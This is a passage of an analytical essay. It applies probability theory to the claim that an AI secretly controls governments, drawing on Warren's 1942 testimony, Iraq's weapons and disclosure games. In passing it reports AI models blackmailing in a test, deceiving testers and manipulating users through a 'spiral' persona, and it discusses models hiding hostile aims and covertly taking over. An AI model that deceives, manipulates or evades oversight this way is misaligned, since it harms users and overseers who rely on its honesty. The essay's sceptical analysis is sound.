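Two people consider the central belief that an AI steers a ministry and the auxiliary hypothesis that, if it did, the ministry's logs would show it. The logs turn out to be clean. The first person, who began with a credence of 0.9 in the central belief and 0.5 in the auxiliary hypothesis, ends with about 0.82 in the central belief. The second, who began with 0.1 and 0.9, ends with about 0.01. Both have followed the same rule correctly. The first mostly rejects the auxiliary hypothesis and the second mostly rejects the central belief, so an onlooker might think the first had ignored the evidence.

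Gershman (2019) similarly concludes that people in general can be rational in resisting evidence against a central hypothesis if they start with a strong belief in it and tend to adopt auxiliary hypotheses that make that evidence probable.

This may seem to excuse believers too easily, since anybody can start with a credence of 0.9. Poth and Dolega respond by examining where starting credences come from. Following Strevens, they distinguish "glorious" rescues of a theory from "desperate" ones. Positing Neptune was a glorious rescue of Newton's theory because the theory had a long record of success, while the belief that there were only seven planets had much less support. They also count Watergate as a glorious rescue. When the Nixon administration denied involvement, people who suspected a plot gave up the assumption that its members were telling the truth, and the White House tapes later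 proved them right.

One example of a desperate rescue concerns the theory that Bill Gates planned the Covid-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. Shown a photograph of Gates being vaccinated, a believer might say that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water. The believer would then be giving up a well-supported belief, that health workers are generally honest, to save one with almost no support.

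The difference is one of degree, and often people can see it only afterwards. Poth and Dolega admit that many glorious rescues in science may have looked desperate at the time, and that their account cannot clearly settle a disputed case such as the CIA's alleged part in the American crack epidemic. The hidden-rule hypothesis seems easier to classify. It has no record of successful predictions, so a supporter who stops assuming that independent logs are reliable is giving up a stronger belief to protect a weaker one. A single confirmed prediction, for example that a set of printed briefings would not match the files, would begin to change that.

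In Poth and Dolega's formula, even a reasonable rescue lowers the credence in the central belief, unless that credence was already 0 or 1 or the auxiliary hypothesis had no chance of being true. One rescue may lower it only slightly, but the reductions multiply. Suppose that ten separate checks find nothing, and that a supporter has to assume ten cover-ups to keep believing the claim in the running example. If each cover-up had an even chance of succeeding and they were independent, the chance that all ten succeeded would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Someone who gave the claim a credence of 0.1 before the checks could give only about 0.0001 to the claim together with all ten cover-ups.

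A supporter could reply that the cover-ups are not independent, because the same AI carried them all out, and an AI that can fool one auditor can probably fool the next. If the first cover-up has a 50% chance of working and each later one has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that all ten succeed is about 19%. The reply is fair, but the supporter is now assuming an AI that is good at deceiving auditors in general, and such an AI is less likely to exist than one that got lucky once.

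### Whether falsifiability runs both ways

The claim that an AI already secretly controls events may be unfalsifiable. Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether its denial would then avoid the same problem.

On one view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories. They are falsifiable relative to each other if people expect to find evidence that would favour one over the other. If they predict the same observations, they are equally unfalsifiable, and neither side can use that as an objection to the other.

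The other commenter defended the ordinary definition, under which one theory can be falsifiable when its rival is not. For example, if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would falsify the claim "Jesus will not come again". If he did not, that would not falsify "Jesus will come again", because that claim sets no date. The first commenter replied that anyone who expects a return must give some probability to its happening tomorrow. Each day without a return is then slight evidence against the claim, and enough such days would come close to refuting it. Strictly requiring that evidence could logically contradict a theory would also rule out respectable theories in cosmology, some of which allow a tiny chance of almost any observation.

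Part of this dispute is about what "falsifiable" means, and the two meanings give different results for claims of hidden AI rule. In the ordinary sense, "no AI secretly rules" is falsifiable because one confirmed discovery would refute it, but "some AI secretly rules" is not, because no search can cover every place an AI might be. In the comparative sense, the running example and its denial are both testable, because they imply different things about what investigators would find in the briefings.

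The total-concealment version is difficult for sceptics because the AI makes the world look exactly as it would if no AI were in charge, so no observation can be evidence against it. Showing that this version is unfalsifiable does not show that it is false. People who reject it need some other reason, such as that it was very improbable to begin with.

### Forecasts of doom and claims about the present

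People who warn that AI may destroy humanity are also accused of making unfalsifiable claims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that superintelligent AIs built with anything like current methods would have alien goals and kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about existing AIs. They call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligent systems will do.

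Yudkowsky and Soares list some behaviour of existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare, and human rather than alien. They also object to the idea that AIs might be friendly only on the surface. They compare it to the idea that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be trying to poison everybody, which nobody should take seriously without specific evidence. They think it is logically possible but implausible that today's AIs are all hiding a plan to take over.

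S.K., a pseudonymous LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, disputes that the failings are merely human. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online, which is hard to explain by any ordinary human motive. S.K. also argues that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. In S.K.'s view, the absence of attempts is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger model would do.

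A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that until then people have to rely partly on reasoning about what such systems would do. Researchers can sometimes produce the behaviour early in an artificial test, but critics then dismiss the test as artificial.

These replies explain why the most important evidence might come late, but a theory should still make some earlier predictions. On LessWrong, a critic argued that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to be 99% sure of doom should be able to predict other things too. A defender answered that the pessimists had predicted AGI within a lifetime, and that it would act as an agent rather than a tool, when most people expected neither. That is a fair answer to people who doubted that such AI was coming,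 but not to someone who expected the same AI and thinks it will be safe, because the two sides agree about everything up to the point where the danger begins.

A person who says that an AI already rules cannot argue that it is too early to expect evidence. The AI in the running example must already have the necessary abilities and have been using them since the middle of 2025. By now there should be well over a year of altered briefings and decisions biased in the same direction. S.K.'s defence of the forecasts even counts against the hypothesis, because if no known model could take over, the AI in control must be either an unknown model or a known one hiding most of its abilities.

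A forecaster also doesn't need a cover-up to explain why disaster hasn't happened yet. The exception is a forecast that includes the claim that today's models already have hostile aims and are hiding them until they are stronger. That claim is about the present, so the objection about the cookies applies to it as much as to claims of hidden rule. The strength of the objection depends on how likely the plot was in the first place, which is harder to judge for advanced AI because people have much less experience of it than of colleagues who bring in cookies.

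## What the absence of evidence shows when someone may be hiding it

When people search for signs of a hidden AI and find none, a sceptic takes that as a reason to doubt that the AI exists, while a believer replies that an AI trying to hide would leave no signs. Probability theory gives a way to work out how far each is right.

### The likelihood ratio of finding nothing

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here with odds. A credence of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then:

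new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a credence of 1% to the running example, in which one AI has secretly steered several governments since mid-2025. Investigators compare printed briefings with the stored files. If the claim is true, they have a 60% chance of finding a mismatch. If it is false, they have a 2% chance of finding one anyway, perhaps because a clerk saved the wrong draft.

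They find nothing. The probability of that was 40% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.41. This lowers the odds that the claim is true from 1:99 to about 1:243, a credence of about 0.4%.

The same calculation can be done by counting. Of 10,000 imaginary worlds, the AI is in control in 100. The search finds nothing in 40 of those and in 9,702 of the other 9,900. Someone whose search found nothing could be in any of these 9,742 worlds, and the AI is in control in only 40 of them.

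Now suppose the AI covers its tracks so well that the search would come up empty 95% of the time even if the claim were true. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, and an empty search lowers the credence only from 1% to about 0.97%. The believer is right that an empty search means little when the hider is good, but it is still slight evidence against the claim.

Good concealment also makes a discovery less convincing. A mismatch would raise the credence from 1% to about 23% in the original search, but to only about 2.5% against the skilled concealer, because nearly all the mismatches investigators found would then be clerks' mistakes.

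Weak evidence can add up. Even against the skilled concealer, 23 empty searches would cut the odds by more than half if the searches were independent. They probably would not be independent, so investigators would learn more from a new kind of search than from repeating the old one.

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in 2009, using fossils as his main example. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once lived, and finding a fossil of one would support common ancestry. Failing to find one must therefore count against it, but only very slightly, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only some of those. If nobody has dug at all, the lack of a fossil is equally probable whether or not the species share an ancestor, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

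Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with holes too big to hold fish shorter than ten inches. A catch of long fish from that net is no evidence about whether the lake has short ones. Similarly, if a search can detect only clumsy forgeries, finding none is little evidence against the existence of an AI that forges well.

Many people who say they have seen no evidence that an AI secretly controls events have never looked for any, so their own experience is almost no evidence against the claim. The fact that they haven't heard of anyone else finding any is stronger evidence, because a confirmed discovery would be among the biggest news stories in history.

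In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts only when people strongly expected to find something. Researchers who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, yet they still argue from what is missing. Brewer thinks this is justified because they can use missing evidence to investigate their supporting assumptions. In the running example, an investigator whose search found nothing would then check whether the stored files were complete and whether the printouts really dated from the day of the briefing. This is good advice, and the investigator can follow it while also slightly lowering their confidence in the claim.

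### Why silence cannot support what a discovery would support

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing on the Blog of the APA, calls conspiracy theories the only theories that predict an absence of evidence in their favour. But finding no evidence is usually even more likely if there is no conspiracy, so it doesn't confirm the theory just because the theory predicted it.

A short proof makes this exact. Write C for the claim and E for a search that finds something. Before the search, the credence in C must satisfy:

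P(C) = P(C|E) × P(E) + P(C|not E) × P(not E)

The credence before the search is therefore an average of the two credences that could follow it, weighted by the probability of each result. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if finding something would raise the credence, finding nothing must lower it, provided that both results are possible.

The first search above had a 2.58% chance of finding a mismatch, which would raise the credence from 1% to about 23.3%, and a 97.42% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 0.41%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 1%, the same as the credence before the search. This is true of any search, so nobody can design one that they should expect, on average, to make them more confident.

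The name many people now use for this result comes from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Statisticians knew the result earlier, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 work by Goldstein for it. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Fear in prison also counted as proof, as did calm, which was taken for a bold front. Spee could compare the many trials he had seen, but anyone who attended only one would have heard half of the argument, which might have sounded reasonable.

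The same algebra sets a limit on how much an empty search could ever help the believer. Let *d* be the probability that the search finds something if the claim is true, and *f* the probability that it finds something if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is:

(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

Since *d* cannot be less than 0, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). With a false-alarm rate of 2%, that is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. In the running example, an empty search could raise the credence from 1% to at most about 1.02%.

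Even this tiny rise would require the AI to correct the clerk's mistakes as well as remove its own traces, which would be a strange thing to do. An empty search counts in favour of the AI's existence only if the ratio is above 1. That requires *d* to be smaller than *f*, meaning that searches find mismatches less often when the AI rules than when it doesn't. If the AI removed only its own traces, the clerk's mistakes would remain, so *d* would be no lower than *f*.

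### When it is too quiet

The limit is low in this example because false alarms are rare. Where they are common, their absence can be suspicious.

Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, reported steady gains to his investors for years, with hardly any losing months. The analyst Harry Markopolos warned American regulators that the results were too smooth to be real, years before the scheme collapsed in 2008. The scarcity of losses was good evidence of fraud because an honest fund would almost certainly have had more.

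Suppose a ministry has a program that checks its briefings for oddities and flags something in 90% of weeks even when nobody has interfered. The false-alarm rate *f* is now 0.9, so a silent week could multiply the odds of interference by as much as 10. If an AI tampering with the briefings would suppress the flags half the time, a silent week multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, which raises a credence of 1% to about 4.8%.

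But the program might also have stopped working. If there was a 5% chance of that beforehand, the silent week raises the probability of a fault to about 34% and that of the AI explanation to only about 3.5%. The sensible response would be to check the program.

A complete lack of alarms across many searches can also be suspicious. A hundred independent searches, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, should produce about two false alarms, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. If none of the hundred raised an alarm, the likelihood ratio in favour of a hidden AI could in theory reach about 7.5. Again, there are more ordinary explanations, such as auditors copying last year's report or a false-alarm rate lower than anyone thought.

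"It's too quiet" can be a good argument that something is being hidden, but the person making it has to know how much evidence would normally appear and show that some of it is missing. People who suspect that an AI secretly controls events rarely try to do this. Companies and journalists also often report AI systems that misbehave, so the news about AI isn't quiet in any ordinary sense.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

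The best-known example of treating silence as a threat comes from the Second World War. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren testified in San Francisco before a congressional committee that was considering whether to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The fear was of a "fifth column", a group inside a country that secretly works for its enemy.

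The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the testimony as an example of bad reasoning in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, and Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) made it famous among readers interested in probability. Warren was California's attorney general when he testified, not its governor, as Dawes has it. He won his first election as governor later that year, as Hiltzik (2021) notes. Dawes also has a questioner point out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, but *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* shows that Warren raised the point himself. He complained that many people took the lack of sabotage to mean that nobody had planned any, and he called that lack "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that the saboteurs were waiting for a chosen date, as the planners of Pearl Harbor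 had.

The committee's chairman, John Tolan, suggested that saboteurs would strike at the same time as a military attack and would be fools to "tip their hands" before then. Warren agreed and said that a few scattered acts of sabotage would have put everyone on the alert and spoiled the larger plan.

Yudkowsky replies that a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but that an absence of sabotage would be even more likely if there were no fifth column. The lack of sabotage should therefore have made Warren less worried that one existed.

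Some commenters under Yudkowsky's essay thought this was unfair to Warren. One pointed out that there were three possibilities rather than two: no saboteurs, disorganised saboteurs, and a disciplined group waiting for orders. The lack of sabotage favours the disciplined group over the disorganised saboteurs. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of no sabotage so far | Credence after |
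|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 50% | 98% | 67% |
| Disorganised saboteurs | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Disciplined group, waiting | 20% | 90% | 25% |

The credence in a disciplined group has risen from 20% to 25%, so someone who feared a coordinated attack above all could find the silence ominous without contradicting themselves. But the credence in saboteurs of any kind has fallen from 50% to 33%. The disciplined group has become more probable only because disorganised saboteurs have become less probable. Relative to there being no saboteurs at all, a disciplined group is now slightly less probable than before.

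On this reading, Warren's reasoning was consistent with the rules of probability, but his conclusion depended heavily on how confident he was beforehand. His main evidence was a set of maps showing Japanese farms beside airfields, power lines and aircraft factories. When a congressman asked whether the owners might just have been shrewd investors, Warren said this was possible but could not explain every case.

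Warren relied on a second absence of evidence. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about subversive activity or disloyalty. None had, and Warren found this almost unbelievable because German and Italian residents often came forward. He did not consider that there might have been little to report. Reports of disloyal neighbours would presumably have alarmed him too, and if so, he was reasoning much like Spee's witch-hunters.

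Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, used the same argument when he recommended removing Japanese Americans. *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of a later federal inquiry, extracted online by Digital History, quotes his statement that the lack of sabotage was "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. The government then removed about 120,000 people from their homes, most of them American citizens.

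People with better information were less worried. According to the full report, *Personal Justice Denied*, the intelligence services largely agreed that the threat of sabotage was limited and controllable. In 1943 Irving Mayfield, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, reasoned that Japan might avoid using ethnic Japanese as spies because Americans would suspect them. On the mainland, few people were convicted of being illegal agents of Japan, and most of them were not ethnic Japanese.

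The coast was not suspiciously quiet, either. False alarms were common, and when people investigated them they found ordinary causes. J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, mocked the army over two of them. In one, cattle had damaged power lines by scratching their backs on the wires. In the other, "arrows of fire" near Seattle turned out to be a farmer burning brush. The army and the navy also reported each other's radio broadcasts as Japanese.

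Believers in hidden AI rule can adapt the argument in Warren's favour by saying that if investigators find no careless AI, any AI in control is more likely to be a careful one. That is true, but it is no reason to think an AI is in control. Someone who believes the running example also can't use Warren's explanation for the lack of evidence, because the saboteurs he feared were still waiting to act, while the AI is supposedly already at work.

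### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections but found no stockpiles. After the invasion, American investigators searched for more than a year and concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme.

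A commission appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had started from the assumption that Iraq had these weapons and, in effect, required proof that it did not. They tended to attribute missing evidence to Iraq's skill at deception and to discount evidence that pointed the other way.

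The analysts also misjudged how hard they were looking. Satellite photographs seemed to show increasing tanker truck activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but part of the increase came from photographing the sites more often. A more intensive search is more likely to find both real traces and false ones.

These analysts had much better reasons than Warren to suspect concealment, because Iraq had successfully hidden weapons before. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than foreign governments had realised. Iraq also denied for years that it had an offensive biological weapons programme, and admitted it only in 1995.

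Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* (2020) treats this kind of background as decisive, much as Napolitano did in the example of Anna and the vaccines. People who reinterpret contrary evidence without independent reasons to believe in the conspiracy are arguing in a circle. They say the evidence supports the theory because it is fake, and that it must be fake because the theory is true. A later Cardiff article, *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* (2025), adds that some theories include a conspiracy only to explain away evidence, as when people who think the Earth is flat dismiss photographs from space.

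Iraq's record meets the condition of independent support, and it gave analysts good reason to keep their belief after one empty inspection. But it could not turn the empty inspection into evidence of weapons. That would have required inspectors to be more likely to find nothing if Iraq had weapons than if it had none. Suppose an analyst was initially 90% confident that Iraq had stockpiles, and thought inspectors would find them half the time if they existed. Assuming no false alarms, an empty round of inspections should have lowered that confidence to about 82%, and a second independent round to about 69%.

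The political scientist Robert Jervis reached a similar conclusion after studying the failure. He thought the belief in Iraqi weapons was reasonable, because it best explained Saddam's past behaviour, but that analysts were far too certain of it. They rarely asked what evidence they should expect to see if the belief were true, so they did not notice how much was missing. Jervis thought better analysis would have made them less certain, but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons.

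The alleged hidden AI has no record like Iraq's, since nobody has ever caught an AI secretly steering a government and then seen it start again. Someone who attributes a failed search to the AI's skill at hiding is therefore relying on an assumption with much less evidence behind it than the one that misled the analysts in 2003.

### Silence from someone who could speak

Iraq's silence also seemed damning because the United Nations had demanded that it fully account for its weapons, and a country with nothing to hide would surely have done so. Economists have used models called disclosure games to study when this kind of inference works.

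In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can reveal a lot. Suppose ten people are selling used cars worth £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000. Each seller has a certificate proving what the car is worth, which they can show for free or keep to themselves but cannot forge.

1. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average value, £5,500.
2. The sellers whose cars are worth more than that would therefore show their certificates.
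3. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers had cars worth £5,000 or less, and would offer them only £3,000.
4. The sellers with cars worth £4,000 and £5,000 would now show their certificates too.
5. The same reasoning continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by speaking.

Buyers can therefore assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. This fits the odds form of Bayes' rule, because silence is improbable unless the car is bad. An honest seller with a good car would almost certainly have shown the certificate. As in Madoff's case, something that normally appears when all is well is missing.

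This result does not always hold. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that if some sellers have no certificate, and buyers cannot tell which ones, then sellers with fairly bad cars can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without a certificate. Silence is still evidence that a car is bad, but it no longer proves that the car is one of the worst. Sellers may also stay silent if showing the certificate would put them at a disadvantage.

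Both problems applied to Iraq. It had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and lacked complete records to prove it. American investigators later concluded that Saddam had also wanted Iran, his old enemy, to remain unsure whether he still had them. Full disclosure would have removed that protection. His failure to clear himself was some evidence of guilt, but weaker evidence than it seemed to people who assumed he could easily have done so.

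The inference from silence fails for a hidden AI whose existence nobody has established. In the disclosure game, everyone knows that the seller exists, and an innocent seller can speak up. If there is no hidden AI, nobody can come forward to prove its absence, so the probability of silence is 100%. No hypothesis can make silence more probable than that. The likelihood ratio in favor of the AI's existence is therefore at most 1, and silence can never be a reason to believe in it.

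The argument has more force against a known company that could let outsiders examine its systems. Suppose 80% of companies with nothing to hide would allow this, but only 10% would if they knew their AI was secretly steering governments. A refusal would then be 4.5 times as likely from a company hiding such an AI (90% versus 20%), and would raise a 1% credence that the company was hiding one to about 4.3%. A refusal would be weaker evidence if innocent companies often refused in order to protect trade secrets or their customers' privacy.

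Even this would not help much with the running example, in which the people the AI uses do not know about it and its developers may not either. A company whose developers did not know would be as willing to open its systems as an innocent company, and as likely to refuse for commercial reasons, so its refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

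## Whether superhuman ability to hide changes the argument

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, proposes that a conspiracy hypothesis is unfounded once people can save it from refutation only by making the conspirators "preternaturally intelligent and powerful". This test is hard to apply to claims about a hidden AI, because the people who suspect one assume from the start that it is far cleverer than any human.

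### Why plots leave traces

The test rests on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. A single event usually has many separate effects, and a few of them are often enough to work out what happened. This makes the perfect crime very difficult, because the criminal has to remove each trace separately. A burglar who wipes away the fingerprints still leaves footprints, disturbed dust and flakes of skin.

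Boudry applies this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda took care to hide its plans, yet the CIA and the FBI had together collected enough information to uncover the plot beforehand. They missed it mainly because they did not share what they knew. By about half past nine that evening, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible.

In Keeley's Oklahoma City example, believers had to enlarge the plot each time an investigation found nothing. By Lewis's reasoning, a bigger plot should leave more traces, so believers who keep enlarging it end up believing in plotters who can do almost anything.

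Boudry considers the objection that historians know only about the plots that came to light, so the long record of bungled conspiracies is a misleading sample if some groups have hidden theirs perfectly. The objection is stronger for AI, because human bungling is weak evidence of how well a much more capable machine would hide a plot.

### An ability assumed from the start

The theories that Boudry criticises usually introduce the extraordinary ability only after the evidence has failed to appear. With AI, people argued for the ability first, and for reasons other than explaining missing evidence. In 1965, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

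Assuming that an AI has superhuman ability to hide also makes every cover-up likely. In *Partners in crime?*, Schönbaumsfeld (2024) describes a former student who thought that the Covid-19 pandemic was a smokescreen for Bill Gates's attempt to take over the world. Schönbaumsfeld objected that almost every newspaper and scientific journal would have to take part, which would require an improbable amount of coordination. The student replied that it was not improbable, because Gates funded and controlled them all. This replaced hundreds of unlikely cover-ups with one very unlikely assumption. Such an assumption is more natural for an AI, since the skill that lets it fool a ministry's auditors would probably let it fool a newspaper too.

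Hesse and Weidemann think that any presumption against worldwide human plots exists because the plotters would have to be extremely skilled, discreet and numerous, so it does not extend to a God who has unlimited skill and needs no accomplices. An AI falls between the two because it has no human partners who could confess, but it does need chips, electricity and officials who act on what it sends them.

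Taken literally, then, the hidden-rule hypothesis does not fail Boudry's test, because nobody added the AI's ability in order to rescue a simpler theory. The word "preternaturally" is also vague. If it covers anyone with far more money and information than most people, it covers Bill Gates, and every suspicion about him would automatically count as unfounded. If it means something close to magic, few conspiracy theories fail the test. An AI that forges documents better than any human would have superhuman ability without being magical.

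### What the assumption costs

A believer who starts by assuming a brilliant AI does not need to suppose many separate cover-ups, whose improbabilities would multiply. But the claim's prior probability must still reflect how unlikely such an AI is. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of an AI that could fool every auditor in the world. That person cannot give more than 1 in 10,000 to the claim that such an AI is secretly in charge, however many clean audits the claim would explain.

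The arithmetic is the same whether someone claims a superhuman ability to hide at the start or adds it later. People who add it later go wrong when they keep the probability they gave to a more modest claim. Someone might give a 5% probability to a model having tampered with briefings in one ministry. If every check comes back clean and the claim becomes that the model can deceive any investigator anywhere, they can't simply apply the same 5% to the new claim.

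The independent arguments for great ability also don't establish everything the hypothesis requires. Schönbaumsfeld borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Klein. You see a man called Publius in the street, and a bystander suggests that he might be Magicus's dog, which Magicus has turned into an exact copy of Publius. You need not rule this out unless you have independent grounds for thinking that Magicus has the ability, the opportunity and a motive.

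Schönbaumsfeld adds that even these three are not enough without some sign that the alleged act took place. If a pathologist establishes that a man killed himself, it doesn't matter that his brother could have murdered him and wanted to. This is right about the brother because the pathologist has already settled the question. When the question is still open, learning that somebody had the means does make their guilt slightly more likely. But an argument that machines could one day deceive everybody concerns only the means, and leaves open whether such a machine exists yet, what its goals are and whether it has done anything.

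A claim about all-powerful conspirators also predicts nothing in particular, as Napolitano argued. If the AI could have arranged any budget, the actual budget is no evidence that the AI arranged it.

An unlimited ability to deceive also makes apparent discoveries unreliable as evidence. Boudry uses the assassination of President Kennedy as an example. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans thought that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone, but they disagreed about who had helped him: 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA, and 5% Cuba. If any of these could plant evidence against the others, no document could settle which one was guilty. Similarly, if somebody found a log showing that one company's model had rewritten a minister's briefing, a believer in unlimited deception would have to admit that a rival model or a foreign intelligence service might have planted it.

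Critics of Boudry reply that theories can all be compatible with the evidence without being equally believable, since some were more probable to begin with. This is true, but then only the prior probabilities can decide between them. Mandik (2007), in *Shit Happens*, argues that anyone choosing between a conspiracy theory and the view that things just happen is no worse off with the second. That seems too harsh on theories like the one about Watergate, which led reporters to particular people and payments, but fair for theories about an AI that could have caused anything.

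### Older hypotheses about hidden powers

People argued about undetectable agents long before anyone worried about AI. The best-known example is a parable the philosopher Antony Flew told in 1950, adapted from a story by John Wisdom.

Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers and weeds are growing. One thinks a gardener must look after it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener cannot be felt, smelled or heard either. The other explorer asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all.

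Flew was writing about claims such as "God has a plan". In the essay, which appears in Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*, he calls what happened to the claim about the gardener "the death by a thousand qualifications". People can stop qualifying a claim before it is empty, but they may not notice when they have gone too far. H. G. Wells's invisible man, Flew remarks, could not be seen but was otherwise an ordinary man, so a dog could still have smelled him. Similarly, people could still detect an AI that can edit a ministry's files but not its paper copies. If a believer adds that it can replace the paper, and then that it can change what officials remember reading, the claim becomes as empty as the one about the gardener.

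The philosopher R. M. Hare answered Flew with a story about a lunatic convinced that all the dons at Oxford want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, but he thinks their kindness is cunning. Nothing could refute his belief, yet it greatly affects how he lives. Hare thought that religious belief was like this, and that everyone has some such attitude underneath their other opinions. A person convinced that an AI fakes everything might stop voting or reading the news. Hesse and Weidemann reply that a belief can shape someone's life and still be a mistake in reasoning, which seems right. An untestable belief can matter to the person who holds it without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

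God is the most powerful hidden agent anyone has proposed. Keeley's *God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory* (2007) defends agnosticism on the grounds that God, like a conspirator, might prefer to stay hidden. Keeley was responding to philosophers who had argued that agnostics who find no evidence of God should become atheists, just as people come to disbelieve in other things when no evidence of them appears. Someone could defend agnosticism about a hidden AI in the same way. But an agnostic can still think such an AI very unlikely, and agnosticism is not a reason to suspect that one exists.

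Theologians have also had to explain why a good God would allow terrible suffering. One answer is that humans cannot understand God's reasons, so they should expect some suffering to look pointless and should not count it as evidence against God. A believer in hidden AI rule can say the same about decisions that seem not to help an AI, such as a government's refusal to approve a data centre, because the AI may have a plan that humans cannot understand. But if nobody can tell what serves the AI, a decision to approve a data centre is no evidence that the AI is in charge either.

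In *A giant, cosmic conspiracy*, Boudry (2019) reports an argument by the physicist Taner Edis that liberal theologians can be more conspiratorial about evolution than fundamentalists. To avoid a conflict with science, the liberals suppose that God chooses to stay hidden and leaves the natural order alone. A fundamentalist who says that the Earth is a few thousand years old at least makes a claim that geologists can check. People who find the cruder stories about AI embarrassing face the same temptation to remove the parts that could turn out to be wrong, because that is the easiest way to make a story sound more sophisticated.

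In his 2003 essay "Malevolent Global Conspiracy", the philosopher Lee Basham argued for a hidden human power on a similar scale. His reasons were that governments and other powerful groups have often deceived the public, and that people have only limited grounds for trusting the institutions that inform them. He concluded that there is "a serious prior probability of global conspiracy". In *More Thoughts on Conspiracy Theory*, Keeley (2003) agreed with Basham that neither unfalsifiability nor paranoia is a good objection to conspiratorial thinking.

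Schönbaumsfeld has a different objection, that small deceptions do not add up to a total one. A child who sometimes pretends to be too ill for school could not always be pretending, since pretending works only because children are sometimes really ill. Basham could answer that he was talking about probability, and that past deceptions make further ones more likely. That is true, but mostly for deceptions of about the same size. Researchers have caught AI models deceiving the people testing them, which is a reason to expect more deception in tests, but a much weaker reason to think that a model has deceived the whole world.

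The closest scientific parallels are attempts to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. In 1973 the astronomer John Allen Ball suggested that aliens are common but have set the Earth aside as a nature reserve or zoo, and have the technology to stay hidden from us. Hesse and Weidemann cite this "zoo hypothesis" as a respectable theory about a global conspiracy. The usual objection is that every alien civilisation, and every group within each one, would have to keep the secret for as long as humans have been looking. One careless radio transmission would reveal it. Greater intelligence does not solve this problem, because the others who could reveal the secret are just as intelligent. An AI hiding from humans could also be exposed by other AIs or the companies that run them, any of which might gain by doing so.

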